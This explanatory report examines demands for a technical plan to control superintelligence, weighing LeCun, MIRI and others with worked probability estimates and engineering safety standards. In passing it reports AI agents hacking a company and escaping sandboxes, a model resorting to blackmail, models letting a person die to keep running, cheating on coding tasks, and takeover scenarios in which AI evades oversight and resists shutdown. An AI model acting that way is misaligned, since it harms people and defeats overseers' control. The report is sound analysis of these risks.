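# The demand for a technical plan to control superintelligence: how it is used against warnings of AI catastrophe, and where it has force

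## What is the demand for a technical plan, and who makes it of whom?

"Show us the technical plan" is shorthand for several related requests made in arguments about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction or something close to it. The phrase is not any particular critic's. People who doubt the danger ask those who warn of it for an engineering account like those for bridges or aircraft. People who warn of the danger ask AI companies for much the same thing, though the requests differ more than they first seem to.

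In May 2024, for example, a researcher leaving OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that we urgently need to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, replied on the social network X that before working on that, the field needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine that could outthink a house cat. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* has the exchange, and Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* has a longer extract that includes his comparison with someone in 1925 demanding safe jet airliners.

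LeCun asked for a design of the machine itself, and inferred from its absence that work on controlling it could not be urgent. That is different from asking for a control design, meaning a description of a system, detailed enough to check, that explains why it would stay under human control. He still held the same conclusion in October 2026, after he had left Meta, when Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The technology had advanced a good deal by then. A month earlier, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described "breathtaking leaps" within a year in autonomy, in hacking ability and in the capacity to speed up AI research.

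### The terms of the argument

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one, though several leading companies say they aim to.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Control is the lasting ability of people to direct, correct or shut down a system, whatever its goals. A badly aligned system may still be under control if it runs on a sealed computer, and a well aligned one might run so much of the world that people could not stop it if they changed their minds. News reports often blur the difference. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the company had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted by the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People.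 This Is Not Okay*). Axios reported this as the lack of a plan for human control.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same month, expects this outcome if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. "If that happens then most people could die," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes.

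The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains step by step why extinction might follow. Companies want systems that can complete long projects despite obstacles. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, today's training methods shape how a system behaves, but developers cannot use them to give it a chosen goal or check which goal it has acquired. A system can pursue almost any goal better if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and gathers resources, so people who might interfere are obstacles. A system far more capable than people would defeat them, and they would die because they were in its way or as a side effect of what it built. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of this above 90 percent if governments do not step in soon. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent.

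LeCun argued in a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, that the desire to dominate comes from evolution in social species with hierarchies, and that a machine need not have it. Orangutans, for example, are clever but lack this desire. But MIRI's argument doesn't depend on it. The argument requires only a system that pursues some goal persistently, since being shut down would interfere with nearly any goal. So the better question to put to MIRI is whether the systems people actually build will pursue goals in that way.

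In this report, advocates are people who argue that AI poses a serious risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Sceptics reject that argument or think it unproven. Much of their disagreement is about the burden of proof, the rule for which side loses if neither proves its point. Criminal courts, for example, acquit when the evidence is inconclusive. There is no agreed rule for superintelligence, and each side tends to assume the one that suits it.

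### Four requests under one name

The request closest to the engineering comparison is for a control design. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, in effect made this request of eight AI companies in December 2025, when it graded their safety practices. Euronews (2025) reported that independent analysts who studied the results found that no company had produced a testable plan for keeping human control over highly capable AI. No company scored above a D on the institute's measure of existential safety. The Independent lists Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Z.ai as getting an F.

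Sceptics can be asked for a technical plan too. LeCun told TIME that nobody had begun to solve the safety problem, because no good design for a superintelligence existed. In the same interview he proposed making such systems safe by hard-wiring a set of objectives, so that the system cannot produce an output that violates them. Someone would still have to write those objectives, a job he compared to drafting laws for people. In June 2023 he told the interviewer Rudyard Griffiths that this was a potential solution "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." His proposal is still a sketch, and an outsider could not check it without knowing what the objectives are and why they would rule out every dangerous output.

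A request for a mechanism is about how the harm would happen rather than about safeguards, and it usually goes to advocates. Late in 2025, the podcaster Liron Shapira hosted *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate on whether to ban superintelligence. Tegmark is an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Ball is a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan. Ball took seriously the possibility that AI could help cause a catastrophic cyberattack or a pandemic, and agreed that lawsuits after the fact would not be enough for damage on that scale. But he said he had not seen persuasive evidence for extinction "in terms of mechanically how would that work".

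Newport asks the AI companies how anyone would get to a superintelligence at all. In a second 2026 essay, he complains that they invoke AI that programs better versions of itself "without actually engaging with relevant technical details". Ball asks about a later step, how a superintelligence would kill everybody, so an answer to one question would not settle the other.

MIRI answers Ball's question in general terms. A superintelligence might take the resources that people need to live, remove people because they could build a rival to it, or multiply its machinery so fast that the waste and heat made the planet uninhabitable. Beyond that, MIRI holds that nobody can predict the specifics. It borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a person who plays a modern chess program will lose, even if the program runs on a laptop. A spectator can be sure of the result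 without predicting any of the moves. The comparison is limited because confidence about chess rests on many games already played, and nobody has a record of contests with a superintelligence. A sceptic who accepts that the moves are unpredictable can still ask for evidence that the contest would take place and that it would be so one-sided.

A control design can also fail to address the mechanism by which AI would cause a catastrophe. In 2023, Tegmark described three routes to extinction to Griffiths. In the first, a system relentlessly pursues a goal that conflicts with human ones. In the second, a system perfectly obeys an owner who wants to kill as many people as possible. In the third, companies, armies and governments hand their decisions to AI because those that refuse are outcompeted, until people are neither needed nor in charge. A control design mainly addresses the first route.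 It would do little about the second, where the owner already controls the system, and it could not by itself stop institutions from giving their authority away in the third.

Other requests are for a company to show evidence that a particular system is safe before building or releasing it. Tegmark's model is the US Food and Drug Administration, which a drug maker must satisfy before it sells a new medicine. In the debate he wanted the same for AI, with independent experts judging whether a company had shown that it could keep a very powerful system under control. If the company cannot show this, the regulator should answer, "Come back when you can." Engineers use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use.

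Ball had two objections to this. He pointed out that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about an aircraft's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that it will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write the equivalent statements for a system that does nearly everything. He also argued that researchers cannot use speculation to learn whether a superintelligence is safe, and have to build at least large parts of it in a constrained setting. If he is right, a regulator could reasonably demand evidence of safety before release, but could not expect all of it before construction.

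Something of the kind is possible for existing models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They published an internal review alongside one by METR, an outside evaluator. Their conclusion covers only models already in use in the summer of 2025, and it came after those models were released. Lawmakers have also asked questions after the event. In September 2026, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI about a breach of Hugging Face, an AI startup, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

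Finally, sceptics ask advocates of a ban for a workable policy. Ball did so in a debate with Tegmark that grew out of the Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Ball asked how a statute would define superintelligence. He expected that by about 2030 there would be a system that had largely solved mathematics, sped up many sciences and reasoned about law better than any person. He did not think this system would pose the dangers Tegmark had in mind, but a broad definition would ban it. He also feared that a ban with an exception for approved safety research would give a monopoly to whoever held the approval.

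Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could name the outcomes that society will not accept, such as the overthrow of the government, and leave companies to show that their systems would not cause them. This does answer the request for a policy, but it again requires evidence about particular systems, so Ball's doubts about what such evidence would look like still apply.

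Other advocates have been content to leave the drafting for later. In an exchange reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, called it basically common sense and agreed that it was not a detailed policy. Ball said in the same exchange that he would have stayed silent about a call never to build superintelligence. The words "until proven safe" troubled him because he could not see how the research needed for the proof would continue. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that drops this condition. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Sceptics now have a text to argue with, though Ball's worry that a ban would catch useful systems applies at least as much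 to a permanent one.

### Two directions

When a sceptic asks someone who warns of AI catastrophe for a design and gets none, the sceptic usually concludes that the warning is premature. That conclusion assumes that nobody can build a superintelligence without first understanding it well enough to design it. LeCun holds this view, and told Griffiths that such a machine will not just emerge and that people will have to build it very deliberately. MIRI disagrees, arguing that engineers already "grow" AI systems through training and cannot explain why a given system makes the choices it does. On MIRI's view, AI systems can become more capable without anyone having a design for them, and the lack of a design, which reassures LeCun, is part of the danger.

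When an advocate asks a company for a control design and gets none, the advocate concludes that the company should not go ahead. LeCun would agree in part. He said in the same interview that if people find they cannot make such a machine safe, "we're just not going to build it." Ball likewise doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark does not share their confidence. He told Griffiths that commercial pressure had already led companies to ignore old advice against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to write code. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether companies would stop unless someone made them.

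Failing to provide a plan therefore has different implications for an advocate and for a company. One premise of the advocate's warning is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so an advocate who produced a sound control design would weaken the case for alarm. A company that intends to build a superintelligence is proposing to act, and its lack of a design bears directly on whether it should.

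People's views on extinction do not neatly predict who makes demands of whom. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which in 2023 called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, yet advocates demand a plan from their companies. Newport does not believe that the current kind of AI agent can become superintelligent on its own, but he still wants Anthropic and OpenAI to stop work on agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few checks on what they do. He thinks such agents can do great harm without being superintelligent, so his demand does not depend on the advocates being right about extinction.

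## Does the lack of a control design weaken the warning?

LeCun had made the argument behind his house cat remark at more length a year earlier, in 2023, when TIME asked him why he was so sure that AI would not threaten the world. He began with a fear he attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, that somebody would turn on a slightly flawed superintelligence and it would take over at once. LeCun compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, skipping the test flights and putting a thousand people on board, which he said would of course be stupid. Airliners became safe, he said, through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", much of it too technical for the public to follow. He said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.

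He sharpened the comparison that June at a press event in Paris, as Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). He said people were anxious because they struggled to imagine how a technology that does not exist yet could be safe. He likened this to someone asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?", when the turbojet, like human-level AI today, had not been invented.

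As a series of premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody has a good design for a superintelligence.
2. Engineers cannot work out how to make a machine safe until they know how the machine will work.
3. So nobody can yet say how to make a superintelligence safe, and this is no cause for alarm.
4. Aircraft engineers once knew just as little, and decades of work made airliners very safe.
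5. AI engineers will do the same for superintelligence.

If the first two premises are true, they explain why no control design exists without assuming that control is impossible. That is a fair point against anyone who treats the missing design as proof of doom. But it doesn't show whether a superintelligence would be safe, and LeCun wanted to say that it would be. To support that claim, he needs the history of aviation and two assumptions he did not argue for in either place: that AI engineers will have time for many rounds of testing, and that humanity will survive the failures along the way. (TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died while people were learning to make flying safe.)

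### Is it still "not invented yet"?

LeCun's position has barely changed since. He told Forlini in October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about a recent run of incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face on their own. He called such incidents "totally preventable". In his view, the agents had done what people asked of them, and the companies had put them in leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them.

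Later that month, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. He said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, and that because AI improves gradually across many fields, no all-powerful system can suddenly appear (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also thinks a safe machine would need a "world model", a component that predicts what will follow from each action the system considers. Without one, he asked, how could anybody make sure that the system "will act in ways that are proper or safe" (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*)? His new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build such models.

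He still thinks human-level AI is some way off. In an April interview with Brown University (2026), he said only that within five years "we might be convinced that we're on a good path". His evidence is mostly about physical tasks. No robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and no car drives itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

Superintelligence has still not been invented, so the first premise remains true as stated, but the exceptions LeCun now makes are a problem for the argument. In 2023 he described large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, as an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that by 2026 he was calling them superhuman at translation and at some coding, though he still saw no path from them to human-level intelligence. In Seoul he said that AI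 only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged that it can prove theorems and pass professional exams.

Those exceptions matter because AI research is largely mathematics and software. A system that is excellent at both and hopeless at housework could still break into computers or help to build its successor. So although household chores are a reasonable test of whether a machine has human-like intelligence, they are a poor test of whether people could lose control of it. The 1930 comparison also suggested that the machines in question were still a long way off. Companies now sell AI agents, and some of those agents have broken out of their sandboxes, so at least some of the safety engineering that LeCun left for later is needed now.

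His explanation of the incidents also does little to support his fifth premise. He told Forlini that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, the people he expects to make superintelligence safe by careful engineering are failing at an easier and better understood job. He may be right that they could have prevented every one of these incidents, but a forecast that engineers *will* make something safe has to allow for the fact that they didn't.

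### What a missing design is evidence of

The lack of a control design does not refute the claim that a superintelligence would be hard to control, because people who make that claim expect the design to be missing. Similarly, a patient who learns that a disease has no cure cannot conclude that the doctor misread the scan.

LeCun also expects there to be no control design yet, since he thinks safety work has to wait until the machine exists. Only people who think researchers could solve the problem today with ordinary effort should be surprised. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how much difference this makes. We compare how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, and shift our belief towards the one that made it more likely.

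The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that somebody starts out undecided, with a probability of 0.5 that control is very hard. If it is very hard, the chance that nobody has a design today is 0.95. If control is an ordinary engineering problem that must wait for the system, the chance is 0.7, because some useful design work might have been possible in advance. And if the problem is soluble now, the chance is only 0.2, because somebody would probably have solved it. Against the view that control is ordinary engineering that must wait, the calculation is

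P(very hard, given no design) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58.

Replacing 0.7 with 0.2 gives the result against the view that the problem is soluble now.

| Alternative to "control is very hard" | Chance of no design today under the alternative | Probability that control is very hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineering that must wait for the system | 0.7 | 0.50, then 0.58 |
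| Soluble now | 0.2 | 0.50, then 0.83 |

So the missing design is decent evidence against the view that the control problem is already within reach, and weak evidence against LeCun's view. If we start with a probability of 0.5 for "very hard" and 0.25 for each of the other two views, the missing design raises "very hard" to about 0.68, lowers "soluble now" to 0.07, and leaves LeCun's view at 0.25.

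A person's starting probability affects the result more than the missing control design does. A sceptic who gives "very hard" only a 5 percent chance, and LeCun's view the rest, should move to about 7 percent. LeCun might object that 0.7 is too low a probability of having no design today if he is right, because nobody could design controls for a machine that doesn't exist. Raising it to 1 is an extreme assumption, and it lowers the undecided person's probability of "very hard" only from 0.50 to 0.49. That is about as much reassurance as the missing design can give anyone.

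Whatever the numbers, if finding a sound control design would make you less worried, then not finding one has to make you at least a little more worried. Otherwise you could expect your worry to fall on average, so you should have been less worried to begin with. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, told Goldman (2026) in January 2026 that new research of his own had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". He was right to treat a promising approach as evidence. He remained worried, though, and by September he was warning that humanity is "losing control" of the technology, in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

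LeCun could fairly answer that the lack of a design for superintelligence itself reassures him. That may be a reason to expect more time, but it is not evidence of how hard superintelligence will be to control once it can be built.

As AI improves, it should become easier to tell which of the two views is right. If safety work only had to wait for the machine, control designs should start to appear as systems get closer to superintelligence. Suppose that systems close to superintelligence arrive and there is still no design, and that the chance of this is 0.9 if control is very hard and 0.3 if it is ordinary engineering. The person who had put the probability that control is very hard at 0.58 would then raise it to about 0.80. "It's too early to say" is a reasonable answer in 1930, but it stops being reasonable if AI gets close to superintelligence and there is still no design.

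### Choosing the turbojet

The aviation comparison is also weak because LeCun chose the example knowing how it turned out. Turbojets are a familiar part of life because engineers made them safe. People also warned that airships were too dangerous for mass transport, and they were right, so hardly anyone now travels by airship or cites airships as a precedent. Some pesticides and food additives turned out to be as harmful as critics feared. Critics will always look foolish if we judge them only by the technologies that survived their criticism, a mistake known as survivorship bias.

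LeCun's other examples have the same problem. In a public debate in 2023, he cited Socrates' objections to writing, the Catholic Church's hostility to the printing press, and the belief that train passengers couldn't breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. These warnings were all mistaken, but to learn how often warnings are mistaken, we would need to collect them without first looking at the outcomes, then count how many were wrong.

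LeCun could drop the turbojet example and say that *most* technologies that people raised alarms about became acceptably safe, or that society abandoned them before they did too much damage. That may well be true, and it would be a sensible reason to start with a low estimate of the danger. But no technology has ever killed everybody, and if one had, nobody would be left to record it. Even a complete record could therefore show only how often people have coped with dangers that left survivors to learn from them.

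### Predictions that could fail

A doctor who has no cure still needs evidence for the diagnosis, such as a scan. The strongest complaint against advocates is that they have no comparable evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make this complaint at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), which criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The three run Mechanize, a company that builds AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, and they open by saying that critics accuse them of destroying the world through their work.

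The book's central claim is that today's training methods produce AI systems with strange preferences that developers neither chose nor can foresee, and that such systems would kill everyone once powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues ask what this theory predicts about today's weaker systems, since they accept that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence. If it predicts nothing about them, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that no observation available to us could count against it. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training did not cover, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make such capable language models friendly, yet treat every new finding as compatible with what they always thought.

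Yudkowsky and Soares support their warning with an online appendix to their book, which lists six kinds of misbehaviour in real models. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, several models in a made-up scenario chose to let a person die so that they could keep running, and an earlier Claude model regularly cheated on coding tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one would expect this behaviour if AI systems have "alien drives", but not if making AI nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all too human.

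That reply seems to miss why the list matters. Anthropic ended up with a model that cheats, though it did not intend to build one. Whether we call the resulting drive human or alien, the developers did not get what they were aiming for, and that is the part of the theory that bears on control. S.K., who annotated the essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point: having human drives did not stop Germans from supporting the Nazis. But the list is not evidence that such faults survive repeated attempts to remove them. Barnett and colleagues have better evidence on that question, since OpenAI's models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

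The lack of murderous plots is weaker evidence than Barnett and colleagues suggest. S.K. points out that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by acting on them. Both sides therefore expect no takeover attempts from current systems. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence of its goals, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this with suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of wanting to poison the office. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about people and how seldom they poison each other, and we have no such record for AI systems much more capable than ourselves. Nor did anyone train the coworker to bring cookies, as developers trained the chatbot to sound friendly.

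Yudkowsky has also answered an older version of the complaint by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way. This is sometimes true. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. We know this because physicists have measured many atoms. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also predict roughly where it will be next month, and others can check. A theory strong enough to forecast human extinction should also produce some earlier predictions that can be checked.

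Researchers can already test one point in this dispute on existing models. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and ended up with people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this is the wrong comparison, because evolution could only adjust the genome, which holds very little of what a brain goes on to learn, while training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, where the child will very probably come to condemn it too. If they are right, what developers get should closely match what they train for, even in unfamiliar situations.

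Engineers cannot test a control design on the systems that matter most, and much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on this. They describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "after", when it could do both. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work the first time after it. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the change is so abrupt. They argue that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but much too weak to conquer the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice problems and fix them.

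A middle stage gives people a chance to notice problems, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. S.K. cites *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a company develops a series of models and fails to notice when one becomes misaligned, because nobody can read its reasoning any longer. The story doesn't show how likely this is, but it suggests a test both sides could commit to in advance. They could check whether corrections that worked on one generation of models still work on the next, including when a model could misbehave unseen. Yudkowsky and Soares should lose confidence if the corrections keep working as the models get much stronger, and Barnett and colleagues should lose confidence if the corrections start to fail.

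### A path to extinction

When Dean Ball asks how exactly a superintelligence would kill everybody, he is also asking for something that can be checked. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out much the same chain of steps as MIRI, with two additions. The first is that people find it hard even to specify what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. The second is that an AI that can improve itself may quickly become far more intelligent than people.

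A chain like this is more useful to sceptics than a general warning, because they can see which step to dispute. LeCun, for example, rejects the step of rapid self-improvement. But this version ends with people unable to regain control and leaves out how they die.

The popular versions fill that in with weapons. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes a rogue AI that evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown, then develops biological or chemical weapons or launches a crippling attack on infrastructure. Parts of this have some experimental support. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used an AI system intended for finding medicines to generate thousands of possible chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than any known. But it would take much more to turn a list of molecules into a weapon, and much more again to kill everybody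 with it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a stricter standard for such accounts. It separates human survival, the survival of civilisation and people's ability to shape their own future, because a catastrophe could destroy one and spare another. An account should also identify the barriers that would have to fail, and what might still protect people if those barriers failed. By this standard, the attack on infrastructure might bring down a civilisation, but an account of extinction would also have to explain why no remote community survives. One obvious barrier is that data centres need people to maintain them, at least for now, so an AI that killed everyone too early would not survive either. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds the question of how many people, if any, take part in causing the catastrophe, which matters because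 a human accomplice can get an AI past barriers it could not pass alone.

MIRI's answer, that nobody can predict the moves of a much stronger player, only excuses advocates from describing how a superintelligence would win. They still have to say what prevents it at present and why they expect that to fail. When they leave this out, a sceptic has nothing to examine and is entitled to discount the claim. Axios comes closer to listing the obstacles, drawing on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which judged that today's systems could not make humanity lose control. To do that, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can measure progress on each of these abilities and should be able to see several of them coming.

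However, sceptics sometimes make it impossible to satisfy them. Yudkowsky and Soares did describe one specific path, in the third of their book that follows a fictional AI named Sable, and Barnett and colleagues criticise this as fiction standing in for evidence. A detailed story is less probable than the general claim it illustrates, because each added detail could turn out otherwise. It is meant to show that a path exists and which barriers it crosses. Somebody who asks for a path should judge the story on that, and not on whether events will follow it exactly.

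### How does humanity survive?

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse the demand by asking optimists to explain how humanity would survive. They start by supposing that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then describe four "survival stories" in which something prevents it. In the technical story, some obstacle stops AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy us. In the cultural story, people ban powerful AI or hold back from building it. In the alignment story, powerful AI exists but its goals do not lead it to destroy us, and in the safety story, people can reliably catch and stop the AI systems that would. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who wrote a commentary on the paper, thinks this approach is a real advance because it makes confident people state their assumptions.

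LeCun has told all four stories at one time or another. He has said that language models are a dead end, that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it", that engineers can build in objectives the system cannot violate, and that the whole thing will run in a data centre with an off switch. Each story needs its own support, and they are not equally good. He told the Paris audience that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, so he regards the technical obstacle as temporary. Cappelen and his co-authors think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban on building such machines. Vredenburgh finds that troubling, because it would leave our survival largely to luck.

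Humanity dies out only if all four stories fail. If each has an even chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. Most people would find that alarming, even though the assumptions sound fairly mild. To get below 1 percent with equal chances, each story needs about a 68 percent chance of working. A sceptic who calls extinction preposterous has to defend figures at least that high.

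Near-certainty of doom is harder to defend. For the probability of doom to exceed 90 percent, each of the four stories must have more than a 97 percent chance of failing. MIRI's figure of over 90 percent assumes that governments do not step in soon, which rules out much of the cultural story, but each of the other three must still have about a 97 percent chance of failing. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99 percent, according to Axios. At that level, each story has about one chance in 40,000 of succeeding. Nobody has evidence good enough to support such odds about technical obstacles or public opinion, let alone about a kind of machine that doesn't exist.

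The missing control design cannot make up the difference. In the worked example, it multiplied the odds that control is very hard by less than five, even against the view that the problem is soluble now. Moving an undecided person to 90 percent takes a factor of nine, and moving them to 99.99 percent takes almost 10,000. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities, presumably including himself, is "really just making a wild guess". LeCun also calls all these estimates wild, but he makes one himself when he says that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

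Vredenburgh thinks the four stories fit a sudden catastrophe better than a slow one. In a slow catastrophe, companies, armies and governments come to depend on AI in ways that make the whole system fragile, until a shock brings it down. She compares this with a financial crisis, where banks run down their reserves for years and nothing looks wrong until a shock hits. AI that stopped improving tomorrow could still do this damage, so reaching a technical limit would not end the danger. Whatever saves people from a rogue superintelligence in one of these stories might not protect them from a slow catastrophe.

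Advocates can argue for a halt without being nearly certain of catastrophe. S.K. imagines a superintelligence with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and an 80 percent chance of creating a utopia, and says that nobody should build it until the risk is negligible. Someone who accepts this can agree with much of what Barnett and colleagues say about overconfidence and still want the companies to stop.

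## How do engineers show that a bridge, an aircraft or a reactor is safe?

S.K. wanted nobody to build a superintelligence until the risk was negligible. People who set the rules for bridges, airliners and nuclear reactors have had to decide how low a risk is low enough, and they have expressed it in numbers. Both sides of the AI argument appeal to these fields. Engineers cannot prove that a bridge will never fall down, though the two sides sometimes argue as if they could. Engineers offer a reasoned estimate that failure will be rare enough, and a lot depends on how they arrive at it.

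### Bridges

A part of a bridge holds as long as its resistance, the most force it can carry, is greater than the load on it. Engineers don't know either figure exactly, because the strength of steel varies from batch to batch and traffic varies from day to day.

To show that a bridge was safe, American engineers long divided the strength of each part by a fixed safety factor and kept the expected load below the result. Caltrans' *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024), a manual from California's transport department, gives the old factors for steel as 1.82 in tension and 2.12 in compression. Code writers chose them from experience and judgement. But a designer knows the weight of the bridge itself much better than the heaviest traffic it will carry, and a single factor ignores the difference. Under the current US approach, first published in 1994, designers multiply each kind of load by its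 own factor: 1.25 for the weight of the structure, 1.5 for asphalt and utilities, and 1.75 for traffic. They also reduce the calculated strength of each part to allow for weak materials and other shortfalls.

Code writers set these factors by means of the reliability index, β, which measures the gap between resistance and load against how much the gap varies. If load and resistance vary independently,

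β = (average resistance − average load) / √(σ_R² + σ_L²),

where σ_R and σ_L are the standard deviations of resistance and load, the usual measure of how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Take a made-up beam that can carry 240 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 32. Suppose that the heaviest load it meets in its lifetime averages 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 24. The average gap is 140 tonnes and its standard deviation is √(32² + 24²) = 40, so β is 140/40 = 3.5.

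The US standard sets a target β of 3.5. If the gap follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, the chance of a result at least 3.5 standard deviations below average is about 0.00023, or roughly 2 in 10,000. AASHTO (2010), the association of state highway officials that writes the standard, gives the same probability over a design life of 75 years. That is about 2.7 in a million per year. The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If the average load on the beam were 120 tonnes instead of 100, β would drop to 3.0 and the chance of failure would rise almost sixfold, to about 1 in 740.

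The 2 in 10,000 chance of failure applies to a single member, such as a girder, rather than to the whole bridge. The engineer Dennis Mertz explained this in ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), a magazine column that followed the collapse of a highway bridge in Minneapolis. In a typical bridge, a girder that starts to give way passes some of its load to its neighbours, so the bridge is less likely to fail than any one member. Mertz could not put a number on the difference because engineers have plenty of laboratory data on girder failures but very little on the failure of entire bridges.

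Researchers calculated the index for about 200 existing bridges from around the country and for a simulated set based on them, and found that 3.5 was typical of past practice. The code writers then made 3.5 the target, rather than deriving one from how many deaths the public would accept. Mertz noted that some short bridges had an index of only 1.5, which means a member has about a 6 in 100 chance of failing, yet engineers did not consider them unsafe. The target therefore largely reflects decades of bridges that stayed up, and Mertz called the resulting level of safety "still relatively subjective".

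Calculated probabilities of failure can also be too low. GeoPrac's *LRFD for Geotech* (2007) reports an estimate that foundations fail about ten times as often as the theory predicts. One likely reason is that the theory allows for weak soil and heavy loads but not for human mistakes, such as misreading a drawing.

### Aircraft

The best-known number in aviation safety, one in a billion, comes from the rules for systems on large airliners, such as flight controls and hydraulics. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures by their effects and allows the worst ones least often.

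| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few people seriously hurt or killed, crew overloaded | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

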